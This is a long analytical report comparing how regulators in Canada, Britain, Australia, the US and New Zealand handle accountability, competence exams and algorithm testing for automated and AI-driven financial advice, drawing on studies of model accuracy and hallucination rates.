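Canada's provincial regulators took a different approach in 2015, when their umbrella body, the Canadian Securities Administrators, issued guidance that gave online advice no exemption. A firm that manages clients' investments online must register as a portfolio manager, and an advising representative, a person registered to give such advice, must be responsible for the advice each client receives.

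The software may ask the questions, score the answers and propose a portfolio, but the representative remains responsible for deciding whether the firm knows enough about the client and whether the portfolio is suitable. Not every client has to speak to the representative, but the firm should follow up when answers conflict or leave doubts. The guidance distinguished these hybrid services from American robo-advisers that operated with little or no human involvement. In December 2024 the same regulators accepted that AI could support registered advisers but doubted that a system acting alone could reliably meet the duty to give suitable advice.

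The Canadian model gives each client a professional who can refuse a bad recommendation and who could lose their registration for approving one. The model is hard to scale. A representative who spends two minutes on each new client can review 210 in a seven-hour day, so a service that gains 1,000 clients a day needs five representatives. At ten seconds each, one representative could approve all 1,000 in under three hours, but would hardly have time to read the answers.

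### What each country asks of the individual

| Country | Who is named | What that person must know | What makes that person liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | A responsible manager who meets the standards for advisers; the firm should also have someone who understands the algorithm | How to advise; the technical expert must know the algorithm's rationale, risks and rules | Involvement in a breach; incompetence or unfitness can lead to a ban |
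| United States | The chief compliance officer | The Investment Advisers Act, with no prescribed exam | Usually misconduct, misleading the SEC or a wholesale failure to do the job |
| United Kingdom | The senior manager whose statement of responsibilities covers the activity | Enough to be fit and proper for the role | A breach by the firm in that manager's area, and failure to take reasonable steps |
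| Canada | The advising representative, alongside the firm's senior officers | How to manage portfolios, shown by qualifications and experience | Failure in the representative's own duties, such as approving an unsuitable portfolio |

The Canadian representative answers for individual portfolios, while the British senior manager answers for how the firm runs its service. The British approach works better for large numbers of clients, but it relies on managers being able to control a service without seeing each recommendation. Whether they can depends on how much the software does by itself.

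### The five levels of autonomy

The Mills Review classifies systems on a five-level scale by the role left to the human. The scale is based on Feng and colleagues' *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). The table gives Mills's examples and his assessment of Britain's Senior Managers Regime.

| Level | Human's role | Example | Senior Managers Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator, who uses AI as a tool | AI summarises the terms of a product | Works well |
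| 2 | Collaborator, who plans and acts with AI | AI and user compare savings products together | Works well |
| 3 | Consultant, who guides AI and takes the decision | AI builds a plan for switching products and asks for preferences | Works well, if people effectively challenge what AI recommends |
| 4 | Approver, who signs off key steps | AI prepares a transfer for approval | Accountability stays clear, but oversight becomes harder |
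| 5 | Observer, who monitors the results | AI carries out actions within agreed limits and logs them | Under pressure, because meaningful human control is hard to demonstrate |

Mills considers the regime sound at the first three levels because a person still makes the decision. A senior manager can choose and train that person, check a sample of their decisions and remove them if they perform badly. These are familiar ways of running a department, and they leave evidence. But Mills warns that human review weakens when reviewers have too many cases, lack information or trust the model too readily.

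At level 4 a person still gives approval, but the outcome depends more on the permissions and safeguards the firm set earlier. At level 5 nobody at the firm decides the individual case. The manager's name remains on the statement of responsibilities, so formal accountability is as clear as before. But the regulator may be unable to tell who was responsible in practice, and the named manager may have had no real opportunity to intervene. Mills says opaque models and model drift (changes in a system's behaviour or accuracy after testing) can widen this gap.

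The scale omits an important factor, which is how predictable the system is. Digital X is close to level 5 from the firm's side because no employee approves individual recommendations, although the client still chooses whether to follow them. Yet one of the firm's managers could easily answer for the service, because staff can list every possible recommendation before launch. This is harder when a system is highly autonomous and nobody can list its answers in advance. A firm can therefore regain some control by restricting what the model may recommend. For example, it could let a language model talk to clients but choose only from six portfolios that a qualified person has approved.

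Mills also expects technology to relieve some of the pressure. Future models may be less opaque and more consistent, and better checks before and after launch could help managers show that they took reasonable steps. He gives no date for either development, so a firm launching a level 5 service today cannot count on them.

### No new office for AI

Mills received 140 written submissions, and he reports that no firm argued for changing the regime's model of accountability. Firms wanted to know how to comply with it as they automate more of their work. He therefore recommends that the FCA clarify how senior managers can show that they took reasonable steps, and he proposes no new office for AI. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* concludes that the regime will stay as it is and that the FCA will clarify how it applies to autonomous AI.

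Firms have an interest in avoiding another regulated post, so their agreement is not strong evidence by itself. Mills gives a better reason to keep the existing arrangement. He argues that if firms race to adopt AI, some may treat fines as a cost of growth, and that personal accountability can restrain them because a manager cannot pass a ban on to shareholders. A separate AI officer might weaken that restraint by giving the head of the advice business someone else to blame when the AI recommends the wrong fund.

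The argument for a dedicated AI officer is that AI involves several departments. The head of advice may know what suits a client but not how the model works, while the head of operations may have the opposite problem. An AI officer could understand both, and notice when the advice and complaints teams depend on the same supplier. A firm can get most of that benefit under the current rules by adding the advice model, including its suppliers and updates, to one manager's statement of responsibilities. The regulator would then know whom to ask, and the manager would know to consult the other departments.

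### Parliament's demand for guidance

The Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, pressed for a clearer standard. In the committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), MPs questioned the regulators about who is accountable when AI causes harm. The witnesses included David Geale, the FCA's executive director of payments and digital finance.

In its report of 20 January 2026, the committee concluded that the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority were not doing enough to manage the risks of AI. It called on the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance senior managers must have about the systems they answer for.

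The Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA replied in April. FIN's *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026) reports that all three rejected the committee's claim that they were taking a "wait and see" approach. They said that existing rules apply to AI and that they would intervene in proportion to the risk. But the Treasury agreed with the committee that AI offers significant opportunities if firms adopt it safely, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

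Nobody really disputed that existing rules apply. The committee wanted to know what those rules require of a manager whose firm uses a system that is difficult to explain. In *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, the FCA gave examples of good and poor practice from its work with firms. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, said in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings did little to clarify what the regulator expects.

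On 24 November the FCA followed with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop or deploy AI agents. Such agents take actions as well as answering questions. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) summarised the FCA's message as a reminder that regulatory obligations remain with the business and its senior managers.

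One reason to keep the standard general is that a detailed checklist could be out of date within months. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models between late 2025 and July 2026. Managers might also tick off the checklist's items and stop thinking about their own system. But a few worked cases, stating which steps the FCA would have considered sufficient, would largely meet the committee's demand and stay current for longer than technical rules.

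### A model changes overnight

Suppose a British firm uses a language model from an outside provider to recommend portfolios. For clients within five years of retirement, the service has usually recommended putting 40% of their money in shares. The provider then installs an update, and the usual recommendation rises to 65%. Nobody notices for nine days, during which 300 of these clients invest £60,000 each.

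Each client now has £15,000 more in shares than under the old advice, or £4.5 million more across the group. If shares then fall by 20% while everything else holds its value, the change in advice costs each client £3,000 and the group £900,000.

If the advice was unsuitable, the firm has to answer for it, because it offered the model to clients. The provider may be liable to the firm under their contract. The Treasury can place suppliers under direct regulatory oversight as critical third parties, but only if their failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. One firm's loss of £900,000 would be far too small to meet that test. Even if the supplier were designated, the firm would remain responsible for managing its own exposure.

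The responsible senior manager could not have stopped the provider from updating its model, and the law doesn't require them to. The FCA would ask what someone in that position could reasonably have done to keep an unchecked change from reaching clients. Most of those steps would have come well before Tuesday night.

When the firm chose the provider, the manager should have found out whether the model could change without notice, and whether the firm could stay on a fixed version until it had examined the new one. Kirk and colleagues advise firms to map their "autonomy footprint". Here, the map would have shown that the service recommended investments without staff approval and depended on an outside company. The manager should then have given someone the authority to suspend the service at any hour, and arranged an alert for sudden shifts in the recommendations. Even a daily check of the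 average share allocation would have revealed the jump on the first day.

Small changes to the facts alter the result. The manager would be in a weak position if the provider had sent two weeks' notice to an inbox that nobody read. The manager would have a good defence if the contract prohibited unannounced updates and staff detected the change and suspended the service by Wednesday afternoon, even though some clients had already received bad advice. The manager might instead have relied entirely on the provider's assurance that updates would not affect the firm. O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* that the regulator had warned of this danger in October.

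A British case about an ordinary computer system suggests how such a defence might fare. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new platform run by a sister company, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed and supervised its supplier properly, including by getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready. TSB had planned the move for years, whereas an overnight update may arrive without warning. Still, the case shows that a regulator will hold an individual responsible for poor supervision of a supplier even when the supplier ran the system that failed.

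A small firm may have no power to negotiate with a model provider, which may offer the same terms to everyone. Respondents told Mills that firms often have little visibility into the models they buy, or control over them. The manager can still decide what the firm uses the model for. If the model's behaviour can change at any time and the firm cannot detect this, the manager might reasonably limit it to explaining products, or have a qualified person approve its recommendations.

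The same events would raise different issues elsewhere. In Australia, ASIC would look at how the firm monitored its supplier and whether anyone in the business understood the model well enough to see what had changed. The SEC would examine whether the firm's written policies covered updates by suppliers, and would be unlikely to charge the compliance officer for a single oversight. An American firm that relies on the internet adviser exemption could suspend the service or correct the software, but it could lose the exemption if its staff rewrote the advice client by client.

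A Canadian representative who reviewed the portfolios properly should have noticed on Wednesday morning that people about to retire were getting far more shares than the day before. A representative who spent ten seconds approving each one would have to explain 300 separate decisions.

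## Competence: from examined people to examined systems

The Canadian representative and the Australian responsible manager must both know how to advise. None of the four countries compared so far sets an exam for the software itself, even where the software does all the advising. Whether a regulator could set one depends on how it defines competence.

The FCA defines competence as the skills, knowledge and expertise that a role requires, including a good standard of ethical behaviour. Financial advice requires four abilities, and the 58-year-old with the pension, the card debts and the Harbour Growth fund needs all of them from whoever answers her. An adviser must know the rules on tax, pensions and products. The adviser must also apply them to her case, which includes asking for what she left out, such as the interest rate on her cards. The third ability is declining any part of her question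 that is beyond the adviser's knowledge or permission, or referring her to someone else. The fourth is keeping up to date. From April 2027, for instance, UK savers under 65 may put only £12,000 a year into a cash ISA, down from £20,000, so advice that was right when she first asked could soon be wrong.

### How human advisers qualify

| Requirement | Australia | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
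| Qualification | Approved bachelor's degree or equivalent | None | Level 4 qualification, roughly the first year of a degree |
| Exam | National financial adviser exam | Usually the Series 65 exam | Exams within the qualification |
| Supervised period | One year of work and training | None | Until the firm judges the adviser competent, with at least six months' experience |
| Continuing education | 40 hours a year | 12 hours a year in states that require it | 35 hours a year |

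Australia has the most demanding requirements for new advisers. Its exam covers law and regulation, constructing suitable advice, and ethical reasoning and communication (ASFA's *Unpacking the new professional standards for advisers*). Since January 2024 the exam has been entirely multiple-choice, and students can sit it before they finish their degree (FAAA's *Legislated professional standards*). Afterwards, the licensed firm must approve 70% of an adviser's continuing education hours (Mondaq's *Providing personal financial advice to retail clients*).

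Most existing advisers had until 1 January 2026 to meet the degree standard, although Parliament made an exception for some with long experience. When ASIC checked the public register from late February, it found 132 existing advisers with no qualifying course listed. Some had listed only the exam. The review shows how a regulator can check a human adviser's education from records alone, though it does not show that any of the 132 gave bad advice.

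In the United States, by contrast, a person can qualify as an adviser's representative by passing only the Series 65 exam, which has 130 scored multiple-choice questions and a pass mark of about 70%. Many states waive the exam for people who hold a recognised professional designation.

### The gap for Australian companies

Australia's training standards and Code of Ethics for financial advisers apply only to people. ASIC's *Professional standards* limits both to individuals who give retail clients personal advice on most investment products, or are training to do so. The code therefore does not bind a company whose software gives the same advice.

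*Advice law not technology neutral* (Malavika, 2016) quotes the lawyer Mark Bland, soon after ASIC published its guide to digital advice, questioning the regulator's claim that the law treats people and software alike. Bland expected ASIC's solution, one manager with an adviser's training, to become harder to apply if Parliament raised the standards for individuals, which it did in 2017.

Some of the gap is harmless, since requiring a portfolio algorithm to complete a year of work experience would achieve little. The omission of the ethics standards is more serious. As worded, the Code of Ethics forbids an individual to advise at all when there is a conflict of interest. A company must manage its conflicts and put the client's interests first, but it can still advise. An adviser who earned more by recommending one fund might therefore have to turn the client away, while a program owned by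 the fund's manager could still advise that client.

ASIC does address one part of competence in the design of the program itself, by covering when it should decline a client. According to Bright Law's *ASIC finalises guide on digital financial product advice*, a digital adviser should filter out clients whom its advice doesn't suit, and should make clients actively demonstrate that what they want falls within its scope. This suits a fixed questionnaire, where the firm can decide in advance that anyone with large card debts will get no portfolio.

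### New Zealand's alternative

New Zealand wrote its competence standard so that a company can meet it. The Financial Advice Code Committee's *Code of Professional Conduct for Financial Advice Services 2025*, in force since 1 November 2025, applies to any "person" who gives regulated financial advice, which in law includes a company. The person must have capabilities equivalent to the outcomes of a Level 5 certificate in financial services, a qualification below a degree. Holding the certificate is one way to demonstrate this, but the commentary also accepts others, "for example by reference to the financial advice provider's procedures, systems and expertise".

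The code adapts continuing education to companies. Individuals must plan and complete learning activities every year, whereas a company must review its procedures, systems and expertise at least once a year and update them where necessary.

New Zealand's advisers argued from the start about whether a firm's systems could make up for gaps in an individual's competence. Good Returns' *New code shorter sharper than draft* reports that an earlier draft of the code expressly allowed this, which proved contentious, and that the final code kept only the brief example about systems. Financial Advice New Zealand, the advisers' professional body, still complained in *Inconsistent qualification requirements a lost opportunity for the sector and New Zealanders* (2019) that the code set no minimum qualification for everyone giving advice. The 2025 revision continues to let firms use systems to meet the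 competence standard. Good Returns' *New code for all advisers* (2025) reports that the committee also considered requiring a degree for some kinds of advice and decided against it.

New Zealand's standard is the better starting point for software because it lists capabilities and does not assume that the adviser went to college. However, the code does not set out how to show that a system has those capabilities. People who rely on an alternative qualification or on experience should do so in an "objective, measurable and independently verifiable manner", but the code does not expressly apply this standard to a company that relies on its systems.

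### The argument from the exam

A simple way to fill that hole would be to have the software sit the advisers' exam. Some proposals to license AI in medicine include an exam threshold of this kind. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Regulators accept a pass in the professional exam as good evidence that a person is competent.
2. The exam covers the abilities that advising requires.
3. A given score is as good evidence about a model as it is about a person.
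4. Clients who consult the model will get the benefit of the ability it showed in the exam.
5. A model that passes the exam is therefore competent to advise clients.

AI models can pass professional exams. Patel and colleagues' *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (2025) tested models on 980 mock questions from the three levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst programme. The programme goes well beyond what an adviser needs for a licence. Six models passed all three levels. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 97.6% on the first level and 92.0% on the written answers in the third.

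In law, academics at the University of Maryland gave OpenAI's o3 model eight of the law school's final exams in spring 2025, and its grades ranged from A+ to B. The B was in administrative law. The model's training data ended just before a 2024 Supreme Court decision overturned a central doctrine in that field, so it lacked information about a ruling that human students would have heard a great deal about.

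Medical exam results have followed the same pattern. *Evaluating the performance of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and GPT-4o*, published in April 2025, cites an analysis of 45 studies in which GPT-4 averaged 81% on medical licensing exams, and reports that the newer GPT-4o scored above 85% on nearly all question types in China's licensing exam. In August 2025, OpenEvidence announced that its AI had achieved a perfect score on the US Medical Licensing Examination. All these models are at least a year old and their successors are stronger, so there is little point in disputing that AI can pass these exams.

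The rest of the argument is weaker. Regulators rely on exams, but Australia also requires a degree and a supervised year, and British firms must satisfy themselves that an adviser is competent. Only the American route comes close to treating an exam pass as sufficient.

Exams also cover the four abilities unevenly. They test knowledge well and application up to a point, but a multiple-choice question normally contains every fact needed to answer it, so it doesn't test whether the candidate would find out about, for example, a client's second pension. A candidate who does not know the answer to a Series 65 question should guess, because a wrong answer is penalized no more than a blank, but an adviser who guesses when advising clients is dangerous.

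### What a score implies about a model

Examiners can leave many skills untested in people because they can infer them from the skills they do test. Someone who can answer hard questions about tax relief, for example, will almost certainly notice when a client's figures are impossible. Examiners need to check whether the same inference holds for a model.

In November 2025, the British consumer group Which? published a test of six AI tools on 40 questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights. In one question, Which? deliberately gave the annual ISA allowance as £25,000 instead of £20,000 and asked how to invest it. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both missed the error and gave advice that could have led the user to break the tax rules. Both would probably have given the correct allowance if asked for it directly, so an exam question on ISA limits would not have revealed this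 failure.

Overall scores in the Which? test ran from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity, with ChatGPT at 64%. The test was small, with 40 questions over five subjects, and the companies have since replaced the models behind these tools, so the scores are not a reliable measure of today's assistants. The ISA question is still worth including in any new test.

### When members of the public use the model

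The most direct evidence on whether clients benefit from a model's ability comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised study with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, each about a person with symptoms at home, and agreed on the right course of action for each, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each case.

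The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups used an AI model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Participants dealt with up to two scenarios each, until every group had produced 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the scenarios straight to the models, with no participant in between.

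| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant | Chose the right action when given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants did far worse than the models they used. In all three AI groups, less than 34.5% of final answers named a relevant condition and less than 44.2% chose the right action. The control group was no worse at choosing an action, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the AI users.

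The transcripts show two reasons why participants did not get the full benefit of the models' knowledge. First, participants often left out important facts. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the picture, and participants added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Second, participants often failed to pick out a relevant condition when a model suggested one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Of the conditions that participants wrote down at the end, 38.7% were right, only slightly better than the models' suggestions.

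Small differences in wording could also change the model's advice substantially. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. The model correctly told one to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

The most awkward result for licensing is that tests that might stand in for real users predicted their performance poorly. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 exam-style questions about the same conditions. Those scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did with the same model, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. When AI-simulated patients replaced the participants, they did better than real people, and their results only weakly predicted the real ones.

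The study has limitations. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and models have improved greatly since. Participants were acting out someone else's illness, and a person with a real headache may describe it more fully. The models were also poor at choosing the right action on their own, so the conversation did not cause all of that failure. These limitations do not make the exam a suitable entry test, because a better score did not reliably mean better-informed users. A newer model may well do better with the public, but its developer would have to test it with the public to know.

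Later work suggests that design can recover some of the loss. In a 2025 Google study, 130 Americans tried two versions of a health assistant based on Gemini and preferred the one that asked clarifying questions before answering. The study did not measure whether they reached the right conclusion. The user's training may matter too, because a clinician is much better able than a patient to recognise the good suggestion among several. OpenAI and the clinic operator Penda Health studied 39,849 patient visits in Nairobi in 2025 and found that clinicians with an AI safety check made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than colleagues without it.

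The same two problems probably arise with money questions. A woman who asks about Harbour Growth may not think to mention her card debts, and if the answer lists five options, she may choose the wrong one. Digital X, an older kind of digital adviser, has an advantage here because it asks everybody about debts and then recommends a single portfolio. New Zealand's code requires anyone who gives financial advice to take reasonable steps to ensure that the client understands it. A provider could hardly show that it had taken those steps just by having its model answer exam questions.

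### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, built a test of factual recall around a model's ability to decline to answer. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health and other fields. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) explain in *AA-Omniscience* that the firm chose this design because most tests of AI models, like multiple-choice exams, reward a guess over an admission of ignorance.

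Artificial Analysis' "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer, rather than giving a partial one or saying that it did not know. In November, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Figures published in late October with the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at its high reasoning setting. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists a rate of only 4% for Carbon at the medium setting. A licence for Gemini 4 Carbon would therefore have to specify the reasoning setting.

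The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of all answers are wrong. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test, answers 79% of questions correctly. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67, so it must get about 12% wrong and leave about 9% unanswered or only partly answered. Its hallucination rate is therefore 12 out of 21, or about 57%.

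A more cautious model might answer 60% of the questions correctly, get 2% wrong and decline the other 38%. In an exam with a 70% pass mark, Fable 5.2 would pass and the cautious model would fail, despite giving a sixth as many wrong answers. Which one should advise the public depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Many people asking about moving a whole pension would be safer with the cautious model.

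Companies can reduce guessing when they try. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had dropped from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The firm removed easy questions from the test in October, so the 51% and the later 59% are not comparable. Published figures also vary with who does the measuring. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI had changed its own hallucination figure for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2% around the launch. A regulator would have to set its own definition of hallucination before comparing providers.

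These tests measure only whether a model declines to answer when it lacks a fact. A firm can give its model up-to-date product documents, which should leave fewer facts to guess at. But an adviser must also hold back when the client has not supplied enough information or when the question needs a specialist. A model that readily declines to guess a date may still recommend a fund without information about the client's income.

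### Human advisers also sit exams and make mistakes

Supporters of AI advice can reply that all this holds software to a standard that people do not meet. An American representative may have passed one multiple-choice exam and never advised anyone. Human advisers also fail to ask questions, and their clients misunderstand them too.

In 2018 ASIC reviewed client files from the advice businesses of Australia's five largest banking and financial services groups. In 75% of the files, the adviser had not shown compliance with the duty to act in the client's best interests, and ASIC judged that 10% of the advice was likely to leave the client significantly worse off. Most of those advisers had qualified before the degree and exam became compulsory, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the present standards work, but they do show that software should not be judged against an adviser who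 makes no errors.

The reply justifies comparing AI with human advisers on equal terms, but not relying on the exam. A narrow exam can be enough for people because regulators know a good deal about what else a person who passes can do, and because a new adviser starts with a few clients and usually has colleagues nearby. Software can start with 100,000 clients. If one adviser in a hundred misunderstands a tax rule, a small share of the public gets bad advice, and a second opinion will probably expose the mistake. If a widely used model makes the same mistake, everyone who asks it about that rule may get the same wrong answer, including those who ask it again for a second opinion.

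An entry test that treated human and AI advisers equally would assign similar clients to either a human adviser or the complete AI service. Qualified reviewers would then judge the clients' decisions without knowing which kind of adviser each client had. The test would include clients who forget to mention their debts and cases where the adviser should decline. Firms could use this evidence under New Zealand's code without amendment, since they may already cite their systems to demonstrate competence. The code's minimum of one review a year is less suitable. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a firm that adopted each new version could pass its annual review with the first and be using the second, untested, by the end of the year.

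## Testing and monitoring the algorithm

If a firm often replaces its model, or its supplier does so without asking, the firm has to keep testing after launch. Regulators leave most of this testing to the firm. ASIC has described the steps in the most detail, but it had in mind programs like Digital X, whose rules staff could print out and read.

### ASIC's testing steps

In RG 255, ASIC treats testing as part of a licensed firm's duty to have adequate risk management systems. When a firm applies for its licence, ASIC may ask about its testing procedures and how much human review the advice will get.

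The firm starts with design documents that set out the algorithm's purpose, scope and design. If the program follows a decision tree, a branching diagram of questions and results, the documents should include it. Testers can then check the program against these documents. For example, if the firm hasn't written down which clients should not get a growth portfolio, nobody can show that giving one to a particular client was an error.

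ASIC also expects a documented test strategy, with plans, test cases, results and a record of how the firm resolved any defects. Suppose the design of Digital X's program excludes anyone aged 60 or over. A tester enters a client aged 64 and expects the program to turn her away, but it recommends the growth portfolio because a developer typed 65 instead of 60. The tester logs the defect, the developer corrects the rule, and the tester reruns all the test cases to check whether the correction broke something else. ASIC expects robust testing before the first client receives advice and regular testing after that.

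Once the service is running, the firm has to control changes to the algorithm. It should prevent unauthorised access to it, record what it changed and when, and review the algorithm whenever markets or the law change. Someone in the firm should sign off that these steps have been taken.

A suitably qualified person should also read a sample of the advice itself and check that it complies with the law. ASIC expects reviewers to use their judgement rather than treat this as a "tick-a-box" exercise. Reviews should be frequent at first, and more thorough after any change to the algorithm. The guide gives no sample size, because the right size depends on the nature, scale and complexity of the business. ASIC is more likely to scrutinise a service that gives advice to every client, since a working filter should turn some people away.

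Finally, ASIC expects a firm to suspend its advice if it finds an error likely to cause client loss or a breach of the Corporations Act, and not resume until it has fixed the error. Suspension alone is unlikely to be enough, because some clients will already have acted on the bad advice. The firm should review the advice it gave them, and may have to notify ASIC within 30 days.

### The SEC's guidance and what its examiners found

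SEC staff published guidance for robo-advisers in February 2017, six months after ASIC's. They suggested that a firm's written policies cover testing the code before launch and periodically afterwards, checking that changes would not harm clients' accounts, and overseeing any outside company that develops the software. They also suggested telling clients about changes to the code that might materially affect their portfolios, which ASIC's testing steps do not include.

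In November 2021, SEC examiners reported on their visits to firms that give investment advice electronically. Nearly all received a deficiency letter, which lists shortcomings to correct. Many had compliance policies that did not cover whether the algorithm was performing as intended. Some based their advice on only a few facts about the client. The examiners also described better practices, such as testing algorithms periodically, limiting who could alter the code, and warning compliance staff before a substantive change.

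More than four years after SEC staff had told firms what to test, many had no procedure for those tests, even though the systems were mostly simple. Deficiency letters are a common result of SEC examinations, however, and a missing policy does not prove that any client lost money.

### The FCA's reviews and AI Live Testing

In 2018 the FCA reviewed automated services at seven firms that managed investments online and three that gave automated advice. It stressed that these firms had to meet the same standards as firms using human advisers. Its criticisms included unclear information about services and charges, and poor questioning of clients about their knowledge, goals and ability to bear losses. Testing the algorithm would not have fixed the poor questioning, because a program can apply every rule correctly and still give bad advice if nobody designed it to ask about debts.

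AI Live Testing, which the FCA proposed in April 2025, helps firms that are ready to use an AI system in real markets. Staff from the FCA and its technical partner, Advai, work with each firm to evaluate the system, monitor it once it is live and manage the risks. The first group had seven firms, including NatWest, Monzo, Santander and Scottish Widows. Credit Connect's *FCA launches new AI testing initiative* lists financial advice and debt resolution among the uses they were testing. The second group's projects include detecting money laundering and checking customers' identities, according to Neopay's *FCA announces second cohort for AI Live Testing*.

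Taking part is voluntary and does not exempt firms from any rule. The FCA can learn a lot from watching a few firms closely, but firms that volunteer to have a regulator look at their testing probably test more than most.

In October 2026 the FCA drew on this work and on its ordinary supervision for the examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services*. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, groups the examples into treatment of customers, especially vulnerable ones; governance and accountability; and operational resilience, meaning a firm's ability to keep services running when something fails. Latham expects closer scrutiny and advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect the FCA to act over failings it detected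 at more than 200 companies.

### Which of these rules bind

| Country | Binding | Advisory or voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Adequate risk management systems, for most licensed firms; the duty to act in the client's best interests; notification of reportable breaches | RG 255's steps for testing, sampling and suspension |
| United States | Written compliance policies, reviewed at least once a year; fiduciary duty | The SEC staff's 2017 guidance and 2021 findings |
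| United Kingdom | The FCA's Principles for Businesses; the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to monitor the outcomes their retail customers get | The 2018 review's commentary, AI Live Testing and the October 2026 examples |

In all three countries, the binding rules are broad and the detail about testing is advisory, but in practice that detail isn't optional. A firm that ignores an expectation in RG 255 is more likely to face further inquiries from ASIC. In Britain, Regulation Tomorrow's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025) warns that a firm that fails to monitor its AI's outputs could breach binding principles on skill and care and on management and control. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, expected the FCA's examples to shape supervisors' questions even without detailed rules. A firm that departs from the guidance then has to explain why its own approach was good enough.

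A regulator could make the steps compulsory, as the Central Bank of Bahrain does in *Testing and Updating Algorithms* (2019), whose list is very close to ASIC's. Firms that give digital advice in Bahrain "must" have a documented test strategy with plans, cases, results and defect resolution. They must also back-test the tool by running it on past market data to estimate how its recommendations would have performed.

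In the United States, the SEC proposed a narrower duty but withdrew it in June 2025. The proposal would have required brokers and advisers to test predictive technology for conflicts of interest before using it, before material changes and periodically afterwards. The 2017 guidance therefore remains the SEC staff's most direct statement on testing robo-advisers.

Binding rules would reach the firms that currently do nothing, but they could also keep a testing method in place after the technology has changed. Bahrain's back-testing rule works for a fixed portfolio strategy, but a language model's training data may include accounts of the March 2020 crash. If a tester asks the model to invest as though it were January 2020, it may do well only because it was trained on what happened next.

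### Why language models don't fit the method

A tester can sometimes check a decision tree completely. A questionnaire with eight questions and five possible answers to each has 5⁸, or 390,625, combinations of answers, and a computer can run them all and list every combination that would lead to the wrong portfolio. But people can describe their situation to a language model in too many ways to count, so the firm can test only a sample. Small differences in wording also matter, as with the two nearly identical descriptions of a brain haemorrhage in the study by Bean and colleagues.

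In the FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025), almost all respondents pointed out that AI systems do not always produce the same result from the same input. If a model answers a question badly one time in 50, a tester who asks it once has a 98% chance of missing the problem. Model providers offer settings that reduce this variation, but answers can still vary when clients word the same question differently.

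Fixing a defect is also harder. Digital X's developer could change 65 to 60 and know which clients the correction affected. A firm that uses a language model usually has to rewrite the model's instructions, and a sentence added to stop one kind of error can change answers on other subjects.

Change control is designed for firms that make the changes themselves. ASIC suggests storing old versions of the algorithm, but a firm that uses a provider's model over the internet has no copy to store. It can save its own instructions and the version name that the provider reports. Respondents told the FCA that suppliers increasingly build AI into other products and continuously update large models without users being able to see the changes. Some firms therefore relied only on models they had developed themselves. This gave them more control, but small firms could not afford to build anything comparable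 to the leading models.

A model's performance can become erratic even if nobody changes the software. Respondents described "data drift", in which the information reaching a model moves away from the data it learned from. From April 2027, when the cash ISA allowance changes, any model still using the old figure will give British savers wrong answers about it. A decision tree would contain the same outdated figure, but its owner would know which line to edit.

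Firms increasingly link several models, so that one interviews the client, another looks up products and a third drafts the recommendation. A few respondents said that testing would have to cover how such models interact. If each of five steps goes right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the whole chain goes right about 95% of the time. A firm that tested each step separately might therefore overestimate the reliability of the whole chain.

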